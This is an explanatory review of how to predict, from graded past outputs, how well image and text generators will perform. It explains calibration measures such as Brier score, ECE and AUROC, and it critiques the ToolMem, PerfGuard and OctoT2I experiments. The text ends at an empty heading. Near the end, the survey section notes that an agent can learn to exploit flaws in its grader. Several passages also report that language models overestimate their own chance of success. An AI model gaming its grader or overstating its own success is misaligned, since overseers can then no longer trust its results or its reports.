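# Predicting how well generative image and text tools will perform from past graded examples, and whether the predictions are calibrated

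## What is predicted, from what, and what calibration means

An image generator or language model that does well on most requests may do badly on a particular kind, and the same request can give a good result one time and a poor one the next. Performance prediction means using the grades that people or other models gave to earlier outputs to estimate the grade a generative model will get on a new task. Someone with a good estimate can pick the right model, decide which outputs to check, or avoid a task that will probably fail. These decisions also depend on how far the confidence attached to the estimate can be trusted.

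An agent (a language model that carries out a job in several steps) might have to choose between two image generators, A and B, to make a concert poster with the band's name in large letters. In this example, it has a record of 200 earlier images, 100 from each generator, with each image's prompt and a grade from 1 to 5. This resembles the set-up in *TOOLMEM* by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), where an agent learned about six image generators from 200 graded prompts.

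The two averages are only a starting point, because few of the old prompts resemble the new one. Suppose 20 images from each generator contain lettering, and a grade of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. Of these, 15 of A's images passed and 12 of B's. That gap of 15 percentage points is about one standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, so the record favours A only weakly. The other 160 images add evidence about general quality, which may have little to do with spelling.

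### The parts of the problem

The *task* is the request, which here is the prompt for the poster. A *tool* is any generative model that could do the task, and the *output* is what it returns. A *grader* gives the output a *grade*, which may be a score, a pass or fail mark, or a preference for one output over another. The *predictor* estimates that grade. It can be a formula, a trained statistical model, a person, or the agent itself after reading old examples. A *router* uses a predictor to send each request to the tool with the best predicted result, sometimes after weighing the price.

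The predictor learns from past combinations of task, output and grade, so its accuracy is limited by how closely the new case resembles them. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the tasks or tools in the record and the new ones. It occurs, for example, when users start asking for posters but the record holds mostly landscapes, or when a company replaces the model behind a product and keeps the product's name.

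The prediction for a pass or fail mark is a probability, while the prediction for a score is a number, preferably with a range around it. Confusing the two causes trouble with long outputs, because "80% confident" could mean an 80% chance that an answer is entirely right, or certainty that it is 80% right. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) avoid this ambiguity in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* by predicting the score and a range for it.

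### Before or after generation

A prediction made before generation uses only the task, while one made afterward also uses the output, so the predictor can check whether the poster spells the band's name correctly. The later prediction uses more information, but the agent must first pay to generate the image, and comparing A with B this way means paying for two images.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some of the models can do, because a model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its "advance" estimate.

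More information does not always improve the estimate. In another experiment, on longer software tasks, the same researchers prompted ten models for a new estimate after every step. For only four of the ten, the estimates made after the work was submitted separated successes from failures significantly better than those made at the first step.

### One output, an average, or a winner

A predictor can estimate the grade of a single output, a tool's average grade over many tasks, or which of two tools will do better on a given task. Success at one does not carry over to the others. Averages are the easiest to predict because random differences between individual outputs even out. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports on an annual competition for systems that grade machine translations. Large language models did well at rating whole translation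 systems, but older formulas that compare the translation with a human one did better on single segments of text.

Choosing the better generator is a different problem. A predictor that rates both generators a full point too high on every prompt has a large error but still ranks them correctly. A predictor with small errors can rank them wrongly. For example, if A deserves 3.6 and B deserves 3.8, predictions of 3.8 for A and 3.7 for B are off by only 0.2 and 0.1 but favour A. Choosing A loses the agent only 0.2 of a point, so a count of correct choices can make a predictor look worse than it is in practice.

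### Who gives the grades

Expert graders can find faults that others miss. Translation research has a well-developed scheme for expert grading, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which an annotator marks each error, labels its type, such as terminology or style, and deducts more points for more serious errors. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares this with direct assessment, in which annotators score the whole translation from 0 to 100. Direct assessment requires much less professional knowledge but is more exposed to personal preference.

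Ordinary users often grade by choosing the output they like better, and may accept a crooked letter that a typographer would not. From here on, *judge* means a language model, with or without vision, that grades the outputs of tools. Judges can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but they have biases of their own, and a predictor trained on their grades learns to forecast those grades, biases included.

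Human graders also disagree. If six in ten people would pass a poster, the right forecast is 0.6 for one person picked at random, but close to 1 for the majority's verdict. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes proposals to test predictions against the full spread of votes in such cases, because a single "correct" label hides disagreement that may be reasonable.

### Measures for scores

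*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted grade and the actual one:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted grade − actual grade|

where N is the number of outputs. On a scale from 1 to 5, an MAE of 0.5 means that predictions miss by half a point on average. *Root mean squared error* squares the distances before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

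A low MAE can be uninformative when most grades are the same. Suppose that of 100 images from generator B, 80 got a 4, ten got a 3 and ten got a 5. Always predicting 4 gives an MAE of 0.2, so a predictor that uses each prompt and has an MAE of 0.25 is less accurate than one that ignores the prompts. Every MAE therefore needs to be compared with the MAE from always predicting the tool's average grade. (The median is a slightly harder baseline to beat, because no other constant prediction has a lower MAE.) Hsu and colleagues had this problem with scores for text summaries. Their prediction errors were small, but the predictions barely tracked which summaries were better, because nearly all the scores were close together.

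*Correlation* measures that tracking. Pearson's correlation is 1 when predictions and grades rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Spearman's correlation first replaces the predictions and grades with their ranks, so it depends only on their order. Adding a full point to every prediction changes neither correlation, so predictions can correlate highly with grades and still have large errors.

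A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the grade with a stated probability. For a 90% interval from l to u, the requirement is

Pr(l ≤ actual grade ≤ u) ≥ 0.90

and *coverage* is the share of cases in which the grade does fall inside. Coverage well below 90% means that the intervals are too narrow and the predictor overconfident. High coverage is easy to get, though: an interval from 1 to 5 always contains the grade and is of no use to anyone, so a report of coverage should give the width too. The overall figure can also hide a weak spot. If the intervals contain the grade for 78 of 80 landscapes and 12 of 20 posters with lettering, overall coverage is exactly 90%, and it is 60% on the task that the agent cares about.

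The *continuous ranked probability score*, which Hsu and colleagues use as their main test of stated uncertainty, accounts for both accuracy and width. It treats every point on the scale as a possible pass mark, computes the squared error of the predicted probability at each one, and adds up the results. A lower score is better.

### Measures for probabilities

A predictor is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often the predicted result occurs. For example, 80% of the outputs it gives an 80% chance of passing should pass. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so the result for a single output can't show that 80% was wrong.

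The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. (An older definition adds up the errors for both outcomes and gives figures twice as large.) *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) explains that the Brier score is *proper*, meaning that a predictor cannot improve its average score by stating anything other than the true probability. MAE is not proper, and tuning a probability forecast to minimize it makes the forecast overconfident. If 70% of posters pass, an honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected MAE of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected MAE of only 0.30. The expected Brier scores are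 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast scores better.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of passes in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight for the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |share that passed − average confidence|

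ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, so *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) treats it as a tool for comparison, not as a guarantee. With a single bin, a predictor that is 20 points too high on half the prompts and 20 points too low on the other half gets a perfect ECE of 0. With two bins that separate the halves, it gets 0.20. With very many bins, each holds only a few cases, so the gaps are mostly noise. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that a single wildly wrong prediction may barely affect ECE, because ECE works with averages.

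A predictor that gives every prompt the tool's overall pass rate has an ECE of 0, even though it can't tell an easy prompt from a hard one. Detecting this failure requires a measure of ranking, such as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

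### A worked example

A predictor gives each of 50 prompts a 0.9 chance of passing and each of another 50 a 0.6 chance. In the first group 35 images (70%) pass, and in the second 30 (60%) pass. The gaps between predicted and actual pass rates are 0.2 and 0, and each group holds half the prompts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

In the first group, the 35 passes contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each to the Brier score's sum and the 15 fails contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 12.5. In the second group, the 30 passes contribute 0.16 each and the 20 fails 0.36 each, for a total of 12.0. The sum over all 100 prompts is 24.5, so the Brier score is 0.245. Changing the first group's prediction from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers its total to 10.5 and the score to 0.225.

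| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every prompt | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

The last row is the baseline, the overall pass rate of 65%. The original predictor has a worse Brier score than the baseline, even though it ranked the better group first. After the correction, it scores slightly better than the baseline. Lane gives the formula that explains this: the score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. For the original predictor, that is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245. Resolution measures how far the groups' pass rates differ from the overall rate, and it is small here because 70% and 60% are both close to 65%.

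Fifty cases per group are more than enough to establish the overconfidence, because if 0.9 were correct, about 45 images in each group would have passed, give or take about two. Fifty cases are too few to establish the ranking, because the difference between 35 and 30 passes is roughly one standard error. The corrected figure of 0.7 comes from the same 100 results used to test it, so a fair test needs new prompts.

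### Good ranking with bad calibration

Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 did not change the AUROC, because the prompts stayed in the same order. Ranking and calibration are separate abilities, and current language models are better at ranking. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success on the programming tasks, but most could still distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) split the Brier score in the same way for twelve models on 38 kinds of task. The models' confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but a much larger calibration error than their ratings of how much effort the task had taken.

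The overconfidence can be large. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before taking any action. The average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, and by 38 for the worst, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell.

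How much calibration matters depends on the decision. An agent choosing between generators A and B is not harmed by a predictor that is equally optimistic about both. An agent deciding whether to attempt the poster at all, or to hire a designer, needs the estimate to be accurate. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a modest number of graded outputs can be enough to work out how much to lower the estimates, while better ranking requires new information about the tasks.

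### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Papers on judges often use "calibrating" in a different sense, to mean bringing a judge's grades closer to those of people. For example, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) scores English translations from Pali with automatic signals, and proposes to calibrate those signals on a sample of translations checked with the help of reference versions. Here, *judge alignment* means how closely a judge's grades match those of people, and a *human-labelled sample* is a small set of outputs that people grade to measure or improve that alignment.

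A predictor can be well calibrated against a judge's grades but poorly calibrated against experts' grades. Suppose experts would pass 60 of 100 posters and a judge passes 80. A predictor that learns from the judge and gives every poster a 0.8 chance of passing has an ECE of 0 against the judge's grades and 0.20 against the experts' grades. Detecting this error requires some grades from experts, because more grades from the same judge would still match the predictions.

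Alignment does not guarantee calibration either. Even if a judge agreed with the experts on every image, the predictor in the worked example would still be 20 points too high on half of its prompts. A judge can also have the same pass rate as the experts while grading individual images wrongly, for example by wrongly passing ten posters and wrongly failing ten others. When a paper calls its system "calibrated", the reader therefore has to check which quantities were compared.

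### Where the methods come from

The idea is older than generative AI. In 2002 Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft, in *Predicting Query Performance*, tried to estimate how well a search engine would answer a query without anyone marking the relevant documents. Their "clarity score" compares the vocabulary of documents that match the query with that of the whole collection. They reasoned that a vague query brings up a mixture of topics. The score's rank correlation with the quality of the results ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 on standard test collections. According to *PQPP* (2024), later work on search found that predictors do better when they can use the results than when they have only the query. *PQPP* extends the task to prompts for image generators. In machine translation, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004), in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, predicted whether a translation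 was correct, which they determined by setting thresholds on automatic metrics. From 2009 researchers trained predictors on scores given by people, under the name *quality estimation*. This became a regular competition in 2012, and entrants in the current edition, WMT (2026), still predict a numerical score for each segment. A third line of work began when Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed giving every AI system an "assessor", a second model that learns from the system's test results to estimate the probability of each outcome on a new problem. Researchers soon applied this to language models, and *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes a small assessor that could reject almost half of a much larger model's failures before anyone ran the larger model.

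## Experiments with agents that learn from graded examples

Training an assessor takes some machine-learning work and a large table of test results. An agent built on a language model can instead keep its own record of what each tool does well and consult it before choosing one. Three recent systems do this for image generators. ToolMem, which also covers language models, stores written notes about each tool. PerfGuard stores a table of scores, and OctoT2I stores how often each tool passed tests the agent set.

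### How ToolMem makes a prediction

Xiao and colleagues gave each tool a separate memory, which starts empty and grows one graded example at a time.

1. The agent receives a task, the tool's output, the grade, and a written explanation of the grade. For images, a language model writes the explanation after learning which grade a person gave. For text, GPT-4 supplies both the grade and the explanation.
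2. The agent looks up the existing notes that are closest in meaning to the new example. It takes six from each of four categories, which hold what the tool is proficient at, good at, bad at and weak at.
3. A language model rewrites those notes in light of the example. It can add a note, correct one, merge two that overlap, or leave them all as they are.
4. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the 12 closest notes from each category.
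5. A language model reads the tool's name, the notes and the task, and answers with a single number from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made the predictions. In one example, SDXL-Turbo, a fast open image generator, was given a prompt for a pair of socks, one striped and the other not. The agent's memory included a note that SDXL-Turbo does poorly on fine contrasts between similar objects, so the agent predicted a grade of 3. The generator did make the two socks alike, as the agent had expected, but the human grade was 2, so the prediction was too lenient.

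The notes are easy for a person to read and correct, but they lose information because the instructions don't require the language model to record how many examples support each one. The model may describe a weakness seen once in the same words as one seen thirty times, which leaves the agent little basis for deciding how confident to be.

The main text says the image experiment predicts a grade from both the prompt and the generated image. But the instructions that Xiao and colleagues print in an appendix contain only the tool's name, the notes, the prompt and the grading scale, with no image. The instructions for the text experiment don't include the tool's answer either. Both experiments therefore predict grades before generation, which is what an agent choosing a tool needs. The text instructions do include a scoring guide written for the particular task, describing what an answer must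 do to earn each grade, which such an agent would rarely have.

### Where the grades came from

The image grades come from *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a set of 1,600 prompts written by professional designers. Three hired annotators graded how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 for no match to 5 for an exact match. About half the prompts are "basic" and cover objects, attributes, scenes and relations. The rest are "advanced" and also require counting, comparison, negation or similar skills. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Xiao and colleagues used 200 prompts for learning and 800 for testing. They treated the first annotator's grade as the truth, so the agent had to predict one person's quirks as well. Averaging all three grades would have given a steadier target.

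For the text experiment, Xiao and colleagues used *The BIGGEN BENCH*, in which Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) tested 103 language models on planning, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Every task has its own scoring guide, and language models do the grading. Xiao and colleagues used 211 tasks for learning and 485 for testing, and treated GPT-4 Turbo's grades as correct because, they wrote, no human grades were available. Kim and colleagues had collected human grades, but for only four of the 103 models on most abilities. According to Lee (2025), one of the benchmark's co-authors, GPT-4 Turbo's grades had a correlation of 0.623 with human grades. The text experiment therefore measures how well an agent can predict GPT-4 Turbo's grades, including their biases.

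### Results for images

The experiment compared three versions of the agent. The first had no memory and was told only the tool's name and that it was a text-to-image model. The second received the 12 most similar graded prompts in raw form, and the third used ToolMem. The table lists their mean absolute errors alongside the average human grades in *GenAI-Bench*.

| Image generator | Average grade, basic prompts | Average grade, advanced prompts | MAE, no memory | MAE, raw examples | MAE, ToolMem |
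|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.009 | 0.875 | 0.934 |
| Midjourney 6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.085 | 0.919 | 0.953 |
| DeepFloyd | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.334 | 1.058 | 0.986 |
| SDXL | 3.6 | 3.0 | 1.481 | 1.111 | 0.978 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.566 | 1.101 | 0.996 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.645 | 1.151 | 0.944 |

Averaged over the six generators, the error was 1.35 with no memory, 1.04 with raw examples and 0.97 with ToolMem. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that ToolMem reduced the error by 28.7% compared with no memory, but raw examples alone reduced it by 23%. Raw examples did slightly better than ToolMem on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, though the margins are small given that each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, and ToolMem had the lower root mean squared error on Midjourney. ToolMem also gave the agent more to read, with up to 48 notes compared with 12 examples.

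Without memory, the agent's prediction error grows steadily as the tools get worse, as one would expect if it assumed every generator was good. For example, predicting 4.5 for every image would overshoot DALL-E 3's average grade by about 0.65 and Stable Diffusion 2.1's by about 1.45. With ToolMem, the error is nearly the same for all six tools, so much of the improvement may come from learning how good each tool is on average. Learning which prompts suit a tool is harder, and the image results don't include correlations that would show whether the agent learned this.

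A smaller experiment on 100 prompts, in which Xiao and colleagues varied how many notes the agent retrieved, supports this reading. With no notes, only the tool's name and a short overview, the agent's MAE was 0.98 on Midjourney and 1.24 on SDXL-Turbo. With 18 notes per category, it fell to 0.91 and 1.06. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the improvement on Midjourney could be chance. On SDXL-Turbo, the agent with only the name and overview already had a much lower error than the agent without a memory, whose MAE was 1.57, although that figure comes from the larger set of prompts.

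The researchers also prompted the agent to describe, in at most 50 words, the image it expected. They scored the descriptions with VQAScore, the probability that a vision model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what a text describes. ToolMem's descriptions scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher out of 100 than those of the agent without a memory. The researchers did not test the obvious alternative of repeating the prompt. VQAScore is a rough measure that correlates at 0.50 with human grades in *GenAI-Bench*.

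### Results for text

Each cell below gives the MAE followed by the correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's grades.

| Language model | No memory | Raw examples | ToolMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.571 / 0.175 | 1.115 / 0.163 | 0.610 / 0.243 |
| Qwen 110B | 0.602 / 0.228 | 1.155 / 0.146 | 0.600 / 0.246 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.004 / 0.120 | 1.008 / 0.271 | 0.932 / 0.324 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 1.769 / −0.007 | 1.381 / 0.102 | 1.080 / 0.405 |
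| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.546 / 0.313 | 1.085 / 0.140 | 0.551 / 0.310 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.625 / 0.224 | 0.924 / 0.204 | 0.588 / 0.332 |

ToolMem lowered the average error by 14.8% compared with no memory. About nine-tenths of that gain came from one tool, Qwen1.5 0.5B, a tiny model that the agent without a memory badly overrated. Over the other five tools the error fell by only 2%, and for two of them, Llama 3 and Claude 3, it rose slightly. Correlations improved for more of the tools, and the average rose from 0.18 to 0.31, but the predictions still account for only about a tenth of the variation in a tool's grades. They probably correlate even less with human grades. If the agent knows nothing about human grades beyond what it can infer from the judge's grades, that correlation is 0.31 multiplied by 0.62, the correlation between the judge's grades and human grades, which is about 0.19.

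Raw examples helped with every image generator but nearly doubled the error for the three strongest language models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that raw examples do worse than no memory on all tools, but in their own figures, raw examples helped on Qwen1.5 0.5B by every measure. On Gemma 2B, they more than doubled the correlation and left the MAE almost unchanged.

### The missing baseline

Neither experiment includes the simplest competitor, which is to predict each tool's average grade every time. For text, the published figures are enough to estimate how it would have done. If a predictor's correlation with the grades is r, and the grades have standard deviation σ, then

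RMSE ≥ σ × √(1 − r²)

where RMSE is the root mean squared error. The reason is that a predictor with correlation r can account for at most a share r² of the variance, however one shifts or stretches its predictions. Always guessing the average has an RMSE of exactly σ, so rearranging the formula gives an upper limit:

RMSE of guessing the average ≤ RMSE of the predictor / √(1 − r²)

For Llama 3, ToolMem's RMSE was 1.025 and its correlation 0.243, so always guessing the average grade would have had an RMSE of at most 1.057, 3% higher than ToolMem's. The same calculation for the other tools gives limits between 3% and 9%. Because these are upper limits, guessing the average might even have beaten ToolMem. The average would have to come from the 211 learning tasks, but that many grades are enough to estimate it well.

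The raw examples hurt the agent's predictions so much that, for Llama 3, Qwen 110B and Claude 3, they were less accurate than copying one of the tool's old grades at random. Random copying has an RMSE of about σ × √2. By the same limit, that is at most 1.49 for Llama 3, while the agent with raw examples had an RMSE of 1.566.

The experiment did not test calibration. The agent had to return a single number, with no probability or range, so nobody can check whether it could identify which predictions were likely to be wrong. The tools date from 2022 to 2024, and the largest gains came on weak models that few people would choose now. These results can't show whether a memory would help less when all the candidates are good and have similar grades, or more if newer tools differ in subtler ways.

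### Choosing between two tools

Xiao and colleagues then compared the predicted grades of two tools at a time. They left out tasks on which both tools had earned the same grade, since either choice is fine, and counted how often the better tool had the higher predicted grade.

| Average accuracy | No memory | Raw examples | ToolMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of image generators | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
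| Six pairs of language models | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Despite these apparently large improvements, ToolMem exceeded 0.5, about what a coin flip would score, on only two of the 11 pairs. The scores are low because the formula counts a predicted tie as an error. An agent that predicts a 4 for both tools gets no credit, and this must happen often on a five-point scale.

The usefulness of the predictions depends on how often ToolMem predicts a tie, which the paper does not report. Suppose it favours the right tool on 33% of tasks and the wrong one on 7%, and predicts a tie on the other 60%. An agent that chooses at random when ToolMem predicts a tie would then be correct 63% of the time. If ToolMem instead favoured the wrong tool on 47% of tasks and predicted a tie on 20%, its accuracy would still match the published 0.33, but the agent would be correct only 43% of the time and would do better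 to ignore the memory and always choose at random.

The highest accuracies came from pairs in which one model was much stronger than the other. ToolMem scored 0.53 for DALL-E 3 against Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 0.62 for Qwen 110B against Qwen1.5 0.5B. In the Qwen pair, all of ToolMem's correct choices were for the large model, so always choosing that model would have scored at least 0.62. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo against Gemma 2B, where always choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored at least ToolMem's 0.39.

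A useful memory would have to identify the exceptions, and the averages in *GenAI-Bench* suggest where some of them are. DALL-E 3 scores 1.1 points higher than Stable Diffusion 2.1 on basic prompts but only 0.1 higher on prompts with negation, such as a bookshelf with no books. An agent with this information could use the cheaper generator for such prompts with almost no loss in quality, though either generator would probably produce a mediocre image.

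### PerfGuard: a table of scores

Notes in plain language are hard to compare across tools. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PerfGuard*, replaced them with numbers. Their system gives each image generator a score for colour, shape, texture, two kinds of spatial relation, counting, and relations such as one person holding an object. The starting scores come from T2I-CompBench, a public benchmark that grades images automatically. For each request, a language model decides how much each quality matters and assigns weights that add up to 1. The suitability of a tool is then

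suitability = Σ (weight of quality × tool's normalized score on that quality)

and the system prefers the tool with the highest total. For a prompt where counting has a weight of 0.6 and colour 0.4, a tool with scores of 0.5 for counting and 0.9 for colour gets 0.66. A tool with 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.72 and wins.

Benchmark scores may not match real use, so the system also learns from its own results. It runs the two tools with the highest suitability and one other tool picked at random, which gives an underrated tool a chance to prove itself. GPT-4o looks at the three images and ranks them. Each score then changes as follows:

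new score = normalize(old score + weight × η × (predicted rank − observed rank) / 3)

where η sets the size of the step and 3 is the number of tools compared. If a tool was expected to come third but came first, the last factor is 2/3. With η at 0.13 and a weight of 0.6 on counting, its counting score rises by 0.052 before normalization.

The update uses only the order of the images, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. GPT-4o is also instructed to prefer the most natural-looking image when several meet the request equally well, so a generator's counting score can rise because its images look more natural.

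Chen and colleagues measured how often different methods picked the wrong tool for complex prompts:

| Method | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions, read by Qwen3-14B | 77.8% |
| Written descriptions, read by GPT-4o | 72.2% |
| Descriptions plus a memory of past successes | 68.1% |
| Table of benchmark scores | 30.5% |
| Table after updating | 14.2% |

The library held four text-to-image tools, so a random choice would be wrong about 75% of the time. Written descriptions did no better, which fits the poor results of ToolMem's agent without a memory. The numerical table did far better, but the test favours it because its starting scores came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. The researchers also used results on those prompts to choose η and the point at which the error was lowest. New prompts from a different source would be a fairer test. The figures also depend on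 which tool counts as correct, and the paper describes only one ranking procedure, GPT-4o's.

Better choices led to modestly better images. On T2I-CompBench's measure for complex prompts, the system scored 0.433 with written descriptions, 0.441 with the table, and 0.474 with the updated table. The gains may be small partly because the system checks and edits its images, which can make up for a poor first choice, or because many wrong choices were between tools of nearly equal quality. People judged only the complete system, and 73.3% of 15 non-experts preferred it to two rival agents. This is little evidence about the predictions, because the systems also differ in how they plan and edit.

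PerfGuard's suitability scores rank tools but cannot be read directly as grades. A tool with a score of 0.72 ranks above one with 0.66, but the score does not give the chance that its image will be acceptable. The system can therefore pick the best of four tools without warning that all four will probably fail.

### OctoT2I: an agent that sets its own tests

ToolMem and PerfGuard both start from somebody else's grades. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OctoT2I*, built an agent that begins with no record and creates one. A language model first names seven basic aspects of image prompts, such as colour, position and counting. It then writes ten prompts for an aspect or a combination of aspects, and the tool under study makes five images for each prompt. A small vision model answers whether each image matches its prompt, and its probability of "yes" becomes the image's score. The tool's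 pass rate on a prompt is

Pass@1 = (number of images scoring at least θ) / 5

with θ set at 0.8. The agent stores these pass rates, along with a written summary of the tool's strengths, weaknesses and running cost.

Seven aspects allow 127 combinations, or 1,270 prompts for each tool. The agent tries a combination only after the tool has done well on every simpler part of it. For example, it doesn't test counting together with position if the tool can't count. This cut the average number of prompts per tool to 370 and the time by two-thirds, with no loss in the final score. The pass rates are imprecise, however. With five images per prompt, the measured pass rate of a tool that truly passes 80% of the time has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Averaging over the ten prompts for a combination reduces this to about 6 points at best.

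For a new request, a language model uses the record to estimate the quality that each tool would deliver, and the agent picks

chosen tool = the cheapest tool with estimated quality ≥ θ

The vision model scores the result. If the score is too low, the agent tries again, making up to four attempts in total, and returns the image with the highest score. Poor calibration wastes time under this rule, because an agent that overrates a fast tool makes failed attempts with it, and one that underrates it uses a slower tool unnecessarily.

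The best single tool in the library was Flow-GRPO, which makes a sensible baseline. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects, Jiang and colleagues found the following:

| Method | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| Choosing from GPT-5's own knowledge of the tools | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO every time | 0.93 |
| Choosing from profiles written by experts | 0.93 |
| Choosing from the agent's own tests | 0.96 |

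Relying on GPT-5's general knowledge was worse than not choosing at all. Profiles based on tests did best, and the system took an average of 10 seconds per image, compared with 19 for Flow-GRPO. On a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, the system scored 0.662 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.633. Choosing tools at random scored 0.538, so the record does contain useful information about the tools.

It may not explain the whole lead over Flow-GRPO, because OctoT2I can make up to four images and keep the best, while Flow-GRPO's benchmark score involves no such selection. The comparison is missing a version of Flow-GRPO that makes four attempts and uses the same vision model to pick among them. That version would be slower, but it might close the three-point gap.

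OctoT2I can also take on new tools quickly. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, adding the generator FLUX.1-dev after 60 test prompts raised its score from 0.54 to 0.61. Adding gpt-image-1 as well raised it to 0.71. Almost any selection rule would produce some of this improvement when given a stronger generator. In a comparison by 30 researchers on 30 real prompts, OctoT2I won 70.4% of votes against ChatGen, a weak rival agent with a GenEval score of 0.44.

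OctoT2I builds its record without human grading. The small vision model did the scoring for GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, and GPT-4o did it for WISE. If the vision model tends to miss a certain fault, tools that produce it will have inflated scores in the record, and the agent will also miss the fault when it checks the final image.

### Testing the profiles for calibration

Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Visual Generation*, a survey of agents that control image and video generators, group PerfGuard and OctoT2I as systems with "capability profiles". They recommend evaluating the calibration of such profiles when tools, prices or the mix of requests change. OctoT2I is closest to being ready for this because it already records pass rates. One could take new prompts for which it predicts an 80% pass rate and count how many first attempts pass, preferably with people as graders.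 ToolMem would need to predict the probability of each grade instead of a single number. PerfGuard would first need a way to convert suitability into a chance of success.

Huang and colleagues also propose measuring *routing regret*, the difference in quality between the chosen tool and the best one available. Unlike ToolMem's accuracy, this measure penalizes a choice in proportion to the quality lost. They recommend comparing an agent with fixed, random and frequency-based choices among the same tools at the same cost, and with an ideal router that always picks the best tool. The model that selects images should differ from the one that produces the published score, because an agent can otherwise learn to exploit flaws in its grader.

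For systems with a memory, the survey adds tests in which researchers remove the stored experience, shuffle it among unrelated tasks, or replace it with outdated experience. The test with outdated experience matters most for commercial tools, which companies update often. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that such updates could make ToolMem's notes misleading. Their experiments could not measure this effect because all the outputs came from fixed benchmark collections, in which the tools never changed.

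## Predicting image quality from the prompt alone

ToolMem and OctoT2I work from a few hundred prompts per image generator. With thousands of prompts, researchers can train a separate model that reads a prompt and estimates how good the resulting image will be. Making an estimate takes very little computation compared with generating an image, so a system can make one for every available generator before choosing.

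### Why one prompt gets many grades

Most of the generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears, so the same prompt gives different pictures from different noise. *Naïve PAINE* (Kim, Thai and colleagues, 2026) made 20 images for each of 50 prompts with several generators and scored them with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. Average scores differed greatly from prompt to prompt, so the prompt does help predict the score. Scores also varied among images of the same prompt, and noise that worked well for one prompt gave almost no advantage on another. A predictor given only the prompt can at best estimate the average score, and it will be wrong about individual images even when that estimate is exactly right.

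*Adaptive Routing of Text-to-Image Generation Requests* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2024) also argues that predicting image quality from the prompt is difficult because the possible images of 512 by 512 pixels outnumber the possible prompts by a factor of more than e^4,000,000, whereas a language model's possible inputs and outputs are about equally numerous. This overstates the difficulty, since nearly all of those images are meaningless static and the predictor has to produce only one number. Disagreement among graders is a more practical obstacle.

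### Predicting human grades

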